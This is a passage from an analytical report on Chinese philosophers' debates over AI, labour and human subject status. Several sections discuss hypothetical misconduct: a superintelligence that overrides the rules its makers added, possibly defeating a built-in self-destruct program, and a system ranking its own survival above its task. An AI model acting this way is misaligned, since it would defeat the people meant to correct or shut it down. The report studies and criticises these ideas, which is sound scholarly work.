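It also explains why Yuan puts so much weight on the mode of production, meaning how a society organises work and who owns the means of doing it. He complains that optimists and pessimists both look at single effects of AI and miss their common cause. He predicts that under capitalism AI will replace even office workers and widen the gap between rich and poor. The rich may use it to upgrade their bodies and their children's genes. Firms will sell private data, and states will build intelligent weapons, which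 he thinks could lead to human extinction. Under socialism, the whole society would own the machines, and the workers they replace would gain free time. Some risks would remain, such as people using AI against each other in private quarrels, but he considers these small and controllable. He concludes that China has an unmatched institutional advantage in avoiding the dangers.

He is most convincing about jobs. A worker who loses her job to a machine is in a very different position if she owns a share of what it makes. He is less convincing about war, since socialist states have fought each other too, as China and Vietnam did in 1979. Public ownership would also solve only part of the electricity company's problem. It would remove a reason to favour rich customers, but the engineers would still have only two seconds, and they still might not know which districts the software prioritises.

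Yu Tianyu (2025), in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思*, defends a similar view against people who think that systems like ChatGPT have refuted Marx's labour theory of value. Yu argues that AI is itself a product of human labour, so it can take over particular jobs without changing the fact that human labour creates value. But this is a theory of where value comes from, and it could be true even of a factory in which no human decides what to make.

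Duan Weiwen, who published in the same year as Sun, agrees with Yuan that AI has no will or self-consciousness. According to Hou, Duan calls it a "quasi-subject", which imitates the functions of a subject because people designed it to. He doesn't conclude from this that there is little to worry about. He rejects a two-sided division between humans and AI, and distinguishes the people who control a system from those who design it and the ordinary people who use it. If the electricity software cuts off a hospital, Duan would ask whether the fault lay in the company's control or the supplier's design. This is more useful than asking whether "humans" are in charge, because the company may have plenty of control while the patients have none.

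Xiao Feng also starts from what machines lack, but in 2022 he claimed only that AI doesn't have human cognitive ability *at present*, and he expected the move from weak to strong AI to change what it means for humans to be the subject of knowledge. He therefore proposes a division of cognitive labour in which people consider values as well as technical possibility when deciding which tasks to give machines. People are the purpose of this division, and they keep their subject status. The Unique Games proof moves the boundary between human and machine tasks a long way, but it doesn't break the scheme, since people can give up finding proofs and still decide which questions are worth asking. But the scheme needs somebody with the power to enforce the division. A university that lets its researchers choose their own questions may come under pressure from one that lets a machine choose them and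 publishes ten times as much.

Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, opposes the idea that AI develops continuously, as an ever better tool. He argues that this continuity has already broken in places, with a technical break when a tool becomes an agent and a philosophical one when advanced agents become subjects of knowledge. If he is right, "machine 2.0" is the wrong name for these advanced agents, though a subject of knowledge need not be a subject that sets ends.

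### A machine that can reflect on itself

Yuan's article is more a response to Zhao Tingyang than to Sun. Yuan quotes Zhao's warning that AI may irreparably end humankind, or at least human history.

In Hou's summary, Zhao (2018) separates near dangers from a distant one. The near dangers include self-driving cars that have to choose between a passenger and a pedestrian, AI weapons, people who no longer need each other, and unemployment. If AI produces great wealth and makes most labour unnecessary, people who would like to work will find nothing to do, and Zhao thinks their lives will lose meaning. Sun's later description of the "digital poor" is similar, except that they are also shut out of the economy, while Zhao's unemployed could be comfortable.

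The distant danger is a superintelligence that can invent a language and reflect on its whole system. A Go program can search for a better move, but it can't evaluate the rules or consider whether to play. A machine that could examine all of its own rules could decide to replace them, including those its makers added to restrain it. Zhao compares such a being to a god and says humans would then lose their place in the world.

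Zhao proposes building in a program that makes the machine destroy itself. But the danger is a machine that can reflect on its whole system, and such a machine could presumably find the self-destruct program and reflect on it too. The program might still work if it ran before the machine noticed it, but then the makers would have to know when the machine was about to become dangerous.

In *人工智能的心智及其限度* (on the AI mind and its limits), Qin Zizhong objects that Zhao only defines human self-consciousness, without showing how a machine would come to have it or how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes examining how a system ranks the values that concern itself and those that concern its goals, and whether the rankings connect. For instance, one could check whether a system that ranks its own survival above a task gives up the task when the two conflict. But a system could learn to produce consistent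 rankings from human writing, which is full of them, so the test may be better at detecting coherent behaviour than at detecting a self.

Qin also distinguishes two public fears: that AI without self-consciousness will make the world severely unequal, and that AI will become self-conscious and dominate or end humankind. He associates the first with everyday experience and empirical research, and the second with science fiction and normative work. The loss of subject status fits neither description well. It could happen without a self-conscious machine, and in a fairly equal society if everyone had about the same small amount of say.

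Zhao and Yuan both overlook this possibility, at least in their main arguments. They agree that machines would have to become something like subjects to displace people. Zhao thinks this could happen, but Yuan thinks machines can't become subjects and therefore can't displace people.

Wang Tianen (2020), also in Hou's summary, argues that it would be very hard to give AI the right values, because people can't even settle which values they should hold themselves. He thinks a future superintelligence could help to solve this problem. This remedy might well save humankind from extinction, but it could still undermine people's status as subjects. If they asked a machine which values to hold, and adopted its answer because it was cleverer than they were, they would be letting it choose their most general ends.

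*The Crisis of Human Subjectivity in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and Its Resolution* (2025) makes an argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. It starts with knowledge, which only humans produced for thousands of years. The article argues that machines are now eroding that exclusive right and moving on to other fields, that people are becoming "vassals" of an efficient intelligent social system, and that the "loss of subject" is imminent. The wording is close to Sun's from 2022, but that doesn't make the article a reply to him.

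The article gives three symptoms of the crisis: people have less free will, they are more alienated from themselves, and they have no privacy. The loss of privacy seems to be a different kind of harm. A novelist under police surveillance has lost her privacy, but she may still be very much the subject who writes her novel. Privacy probably matters here because a system that knows what people will do can steer them, and the steering threatens their status as subjects. The article's remedies are stronger self-awareness, better technical standards and better regulation. Self-awareness is not enough on its own, since residents of a blacked-out district could know exactly how the electricity software works and still have no light.

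### Sharing the position

Confucian philosophers have argued on both sides. At a 2018 debate, several discussed whether the old Confucian distinction between humans and beasts also applies to robots. Hou reports that Wu Genyou expressed a view close to Sun's, saying that the point of separating humans from machines is to stop technology from alienating people and making society more unfair.

Peng Guoxiang (2020) draws on another part of the tradition, the "unity of all things". The Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming held that a good person's sympathy reaches beyond family to birds, plants and even stones. Peng infers that people shouldn't insist on treating AI as a mere tool under their control. He thinks this human-centred attitude makes conscious AI look like a threat, because it rules out living together from the start. If AI comes to have consciousness and feelings, he argues, people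 should regard it as a human-like creature, and it may turn out to be a friend.

Peng has a point about conscious machines. An attitude of command could create the conflict people expect, and it would be wrong to treat a feeling creature as a tool. But the unity of all things doesn't settle who should decide what. Wang Yangming himself accepted that people kill animals to feed their parents, although they love both. Zhu Cheng (2020) starts from the same doctrine and draws the milder conclusion that AI is one with humans partly because it extends the human will. Peng's advice also doesn't help with the electricity software, which isn't conscious and can't be a friend.

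Similar ideas have reached international policy. In an interview that Zhu quotes, Zeng Yi, lead author of the *Beijing AI Principles*, said human-centred principles were short-sighted because AI might become self-conscious or a moral agent. He said that humans would also have to transform, which recalls Sun's hope for joint evolution. At UNESCO he proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Some representatives couldn't accept the word "harmony", and the text that 193 states adopted uses the phrase "peaceful, just and interconnected societies" instead.

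Other philosophers have proposed foundations for a society with more than one kind of subject. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun argue that AI could be conscious, drawing on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work and not on what they are made of. They then use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could live in harmony. Xia Yonghong (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes mutual benefit and mutual recognition as the principles of such a society. Neither principle guarantees every member much say in decisions. A pet and its owner benefit each other, and the owner may recognise the pet as a creature with feelings, but the pet doesn't choose where they live.

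Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, go furthest. Their diagnosis comes close to Sun Weiping's, though they don't cite him. Developers practise "value alignment", getting AI to act in accordance with human values. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue say people can also take on values from AI. First, people accept a system as aligned although they can't see how it decides. Next, they adapt to it, for example by phrasing their questions the way a machine would. Finally, they neglect whatever it can't calculate.

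A school might use a program to mark essays. The pupils learn that it rewards, say, short paragraphs and a clear thesis in the first line, and the teachers coach them to write that way. After ten years, a teacher marking without the program reads a slow, strange, beautiful essay and sincerely thinks it is bad, because her taste has come to match what the program rewards. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue stress that the AI need not start this. They compare the process to Hegel's account of the master who commands the slave and ends up depending on him.

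Their remedy is a balance between two subjects, human and AI. They admit that present systems are only quasi-subjects, and the equality they propose concerns how people think about AI rather than what it can do. In practice, testers would check whether humans and AI keep the same intentions when they cooperate and when their goals conflict. The law would include AI in the chain of responsibility, and AI could face supervision and even sanctions. Robots would learn values from faces, voices and physical consequences, which convey more than text does.

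They also want to make AI finite, because they believe that human values grew out of a short and vulnerable life. Each system would gradually lose performance or decision-making weight until it stopped, and its abilities, computing resources and social influence would all have limits. These limits could be useful, but it is doubtful whether they would give a system human-like values, since many things with a limited lifespan have no values at all.

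Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue expect to be criticized for helping people who want to speed up technology. They answer that they want more limits on AI and a basis for an alliance with future systems. A more serious objection, which is this report's own and not a published critic's, is that shared status may speed up the loss it is meant to prevent.

Suppose the school gives the marking program a seat on its examination board. A teacher who likes a strange essay must now outvote the program instead of just correcting it. If a pupil's parents sue over a mark, the human members can say the program shares responsibility, even though it has no money or reputation to lose. So they have less reason to read the essay carefully, and the program's standards spread faster.

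Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue have a reply, because they think equal standing would bring the backward flow of values into the open, where people could deal with it. A board that recorded the program's vote on every essay might notice that it hadn't disagreed with the program since March. But the board could keep the same record if it treated the program as a tool. Limiting an AI's life doesn't require a second subject either, because people would choose the limits, and Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue don't suggest asking the AI. If the board switches the program off after three years without its consent, the humans are still in charge, even if the program formally has equal standing.
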